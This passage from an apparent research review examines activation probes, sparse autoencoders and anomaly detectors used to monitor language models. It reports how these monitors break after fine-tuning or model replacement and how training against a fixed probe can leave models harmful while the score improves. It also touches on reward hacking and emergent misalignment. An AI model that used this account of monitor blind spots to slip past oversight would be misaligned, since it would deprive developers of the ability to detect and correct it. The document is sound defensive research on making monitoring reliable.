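Developers also change the model itself by fine-tuning it or quantizing it, which means storing its weights less precisely to save memory. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on a Gemma and a Qwen model, then tested the frozen probes after 12 such updates. The probes covered harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and refusals.

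Quantization lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1 to 3 percent of tests, depending on the method, while fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54 percent. The probes for personal information were the most fragile and those for refusals the most stable. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUROC, so the information was still there but represented differently.

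This suggests a repair that needs no new labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a map A that turns each new activation h′ into an approximation of the old one. The frozen probe is then applied to Ah′ instead of h′. The method repaired all 111 probes that needed it, although Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC or reached 0.70. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found similar drift in models still in training. Probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps, and a map of this kind restored them.

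A monitor can raise many more false alarms after its model is replaced, even if its AUROC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set the thresholds of harm probes to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, then replaced the model. In the worst case, switching from the base version of Mistral 7B to the chat version raised the false alarm rate from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058.

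A shift in the average score can raise the false-alarm rate without changing how the monitor ranks prompts. If harmless prompts have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1 percent of them. Raising every score by 1.3 puts about 15 percent of them above the threshold. If harmful prompts shift by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. In practice, Shire and Kim also had to include the change in the spread of scores to predict the new false-alarm rates well.

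In 18 comparisons covering 16 model updates, false alarms at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one, the update of the Mistral chat model from version 0.1 to 0.2. After that update, the share of harmful prompts detected also fell, from 74 to 37 percent, again with almost no change in AUROC. Under Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes would have counted as out of date.

The best remedy for this failure is to run a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold. In the nine comparisons from the first half of the study, this brought false alarms back to within 2 percent of the target rate. Resetting the threshold can't improve how the probe ranks prompts, so the Mistral probe then caught 35 percent of harmful prompts, compared with 40 percent before the update. Mapping the new activations back to the old ones preserved the ranking but often left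 the threshold wrong. With one common type of map, the false-alarm rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases. A monitor may therefore need both the mapping and a new threshold.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, try to make probes less sensitive to such changes from the start. They choose a few hundred reference texts, called anchors, and describe each activation h by its angle to each anchor's activation a:

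angle = arccos(h · a / (|h| |a|))

If an update rotates all the activations in the same way, these angles stay the same, and so does the probe's input. Other changes, such as adding the same vector to every activation, affect the angles. Probes that used angles lost less accuracy after updates than ordinary probes did. They also worked on different models, where they kept at least 85 percent of their above-chance AUROC on average, but this varied by task. When they predicted the correct answers to questions about common misconceptions, their average AUROC fell from 0.89 on the same model to 0.73 on others.

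There is good evidence that persona directions are stable, but it mostly concerns geometry and steering. Aneja and colleagues found that the arrangement of persona vectors was highly stable between aligned models and their misaligned fine-tuned versions, and that vectors from the original model could control misalignment in the fine-tuned ones. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors from early in pre-training still steer the model after post-training.

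These results don't show that an alarm threshold would still work after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning moved every persona by the same vector, their arrangement would stay the same, but every score could shift. A change of model can also affect reading and steering to different degrees. When Sadeghi and Becker used a linear map to transfer directions between models, the probes kept 81 to 91 percent of their above-chance performance, but the difference in means kept less of its steering effect in 11 of 12 model pairs.

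Some persona directions depend on the training data. Li and colleagues computed misalignment directions after fine-tuning on medical advice and on insecure code, and the directions were almost unrelated. A direction fitted to one misaligned model could therefore miss the same kind of behaviour in another. The stable vectors come from the original model, so they are a better starting point for a monitor.

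Resetting the threshold after a model update is riskier for a persona monitor than for a detector of harmful prompts. A harmless prompt is still harmless after the update, so its score remains a valid reference. But if fine-tuning has given the model a worse character, that change may raise its persona scores on ordinary prompts, and a new threshold based on those scores would hide it. Developers can reduce this risk by checking the new model's answers before treating its scores as normal.

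### Modes nobody has named

Even a perfectly maintained monitor covers only the modes someone thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders seem to help because they produce thousands of features without needing a list of modes, but they leave part of each activation unexplained. The usual quality measure can hide how much is left out.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders that explained 99.96 percent of the variance in the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B. About 99.89 percent of the variance lies along one direction, because a few numbers at a few tokens are extremely large. Nearly all of the 0.04 percent that the autoencoders miss is in the remaining 0.11 percent. They therefore fail to explain 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction, which is where most information about the content of a text probably lies.

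The dominant direction also makes some features unreliable. In five models, an average of 44 to 48 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second autoencoder trained from a different random start. For 50 features chosen at random, the average was 19 to 27. A developer who chose the features to monitor by how much damage their removal did would mostly get features that depend on the autoencoder's training run.

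To fix this, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and add it back to the output afterwards. This made the top features much more consistent between runs. It also cut the unexplained part outside that direction by a third in Qwen, to about 22 percent, but by less than 5 percent in the other models they tested.

Larger autoencoders may not eliminate reconstruction error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that part of the error stays roughly constant as autoencoders grow. Training on a narrower range of text helps somewhat. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), autoencoders trained on a single domain explained about 15 to 20 percent more variance than general ones. However, a monitor for unexpected modes can't rely on text staying within one domain.

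An alternative is anomaly detection, which measures how unusual an activation is without naming the reason. A simple version describes the activation by its standardised scores z₁, z₂, …, zₙ along n uncorrelated directions and adds up their squares:

D² = z₁² + z₂² + … + zₙ²

If n is 4,096 and normal scores are independent and Gaussian, D² averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. The table compares this detector with a monitor that reads one named direction.

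| Change in the activation | Effect on the named monitor | Effect on D² |
|---|---|---|
| The named direction moves by 4 standard deviations | Rises by 4 standard deviations | Rises by 0.2 standard deviations |
| 500 other directions each move by 1 standard deviation | None | Rises by 5.5 standard deviations |

The named monitor is far more sensitive than the anomaly detector to the change it was built for. The anomaly detector can detect a broad, unexpected change, but it would barely register a compact mode switch at a single token. Averaging D² over many tokens would help detect lasting changes, but it would also flag harmless novelty, such as an unfamiliar topic or a rare language.

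Shire and Kim found a similar trade-off when they tested ways to detect model updates that had damaged a probe's threshold. A general test for any change in the scores of harmless prompts caught 97 percent of the damaging updates but cleared only 54 percent of the others. A check that estimated the new false-alarm rate caught 92 percent and cleared 90 percent. They studied changes to a model, not unusual responses, but their results suggest using a general detector to select cases for review and named monitors to trigger automatic action.

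### Using the score in training

Training a model against a monitor, or giving it inputs designed to evade the monitor, can make the monitor less reliable. This can happen without an attacker, because developers may want to train the model on the monitor's score. A better score could then mean either that the behaviour has improved or that the monitor has stopped measuring it.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compared two ways of training a model against a probe. Models trained against a fixed probe remained harmful. When the researchers refitted the probe after every model update, harmful answers fell substantially, and the versions they selected kept at least 95 percent of their original ability scores. The same method made a Qwen model more honest. New probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty in the trained models about as well as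 in the originals.

A fixed target doesn't always fail, however. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, stopped fine-tuning from strengthening a fixed set of features and reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95 percent. Deng and colleagues reduced unintended language switches by penalising fixed features. They judged success by checking the script of the output, so their result didn't depend on the features remaining accurate.

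Once a monitor's score has influenced training, the score alone can no longer show that training worked. Developers then need tests of behaviour, or a monitor that played no part in training. A newly fitted probe can restore monitoring, but fitting it requires labelled examples of the unwanted behaviour.

False alarms can also interfere with training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a penalty for responses that a probe flags as cheating. The standard threshold allows 5 percent false alarms, and the penalty is as large as the reward for a correct answer. An honest, correct answer flagged by mistake therefore loses its reward, which could teach the model to avoid harmless kinds of answer.

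A probe also penalises unwanted behaviour without specifying what should replace it. When asked how to make a bomb, one model trained with refitted probes gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas, which is harmless but less clear than a refusal.

### Which modes each failure affects

In the table below, "measured" means an experiment has shown the failure, or a close equivalent, in a variable for that mode. "Likely" means related results suggest it, and "untested" means there is too little evidence to judge. Much of the code column is untested because no experiment has identified a variable that switches a model between code and prose.

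| Failure | Language | Code | Role | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Likely: some top French features also respond to Spanish | Likely: many code neurons stop firing in comments | Measured: a vector for obeying the system increased obedience in general | Measured: the disclaimer feature also changed the voice |
| New kinds of text | Likely: a Cyrillic name made a German sentence look Russian | Untested | Measured: the choice of training text changed how many attacks a probe caught | Measured: an English threshold did not fit 30 other languages |
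| Changed model | Likely | Untested | Likely | Likely: steering survives, but thresholds may not |
| Unnamed modes | Measured: sparse features missed much of the English signal | Untested | Untested | Measured: the toxic persona feature stayed fairly low in some misaligned models |
| Training against the monitor | Untested | Untested | Untested | Likely: fixed probes for harmfulness failed |
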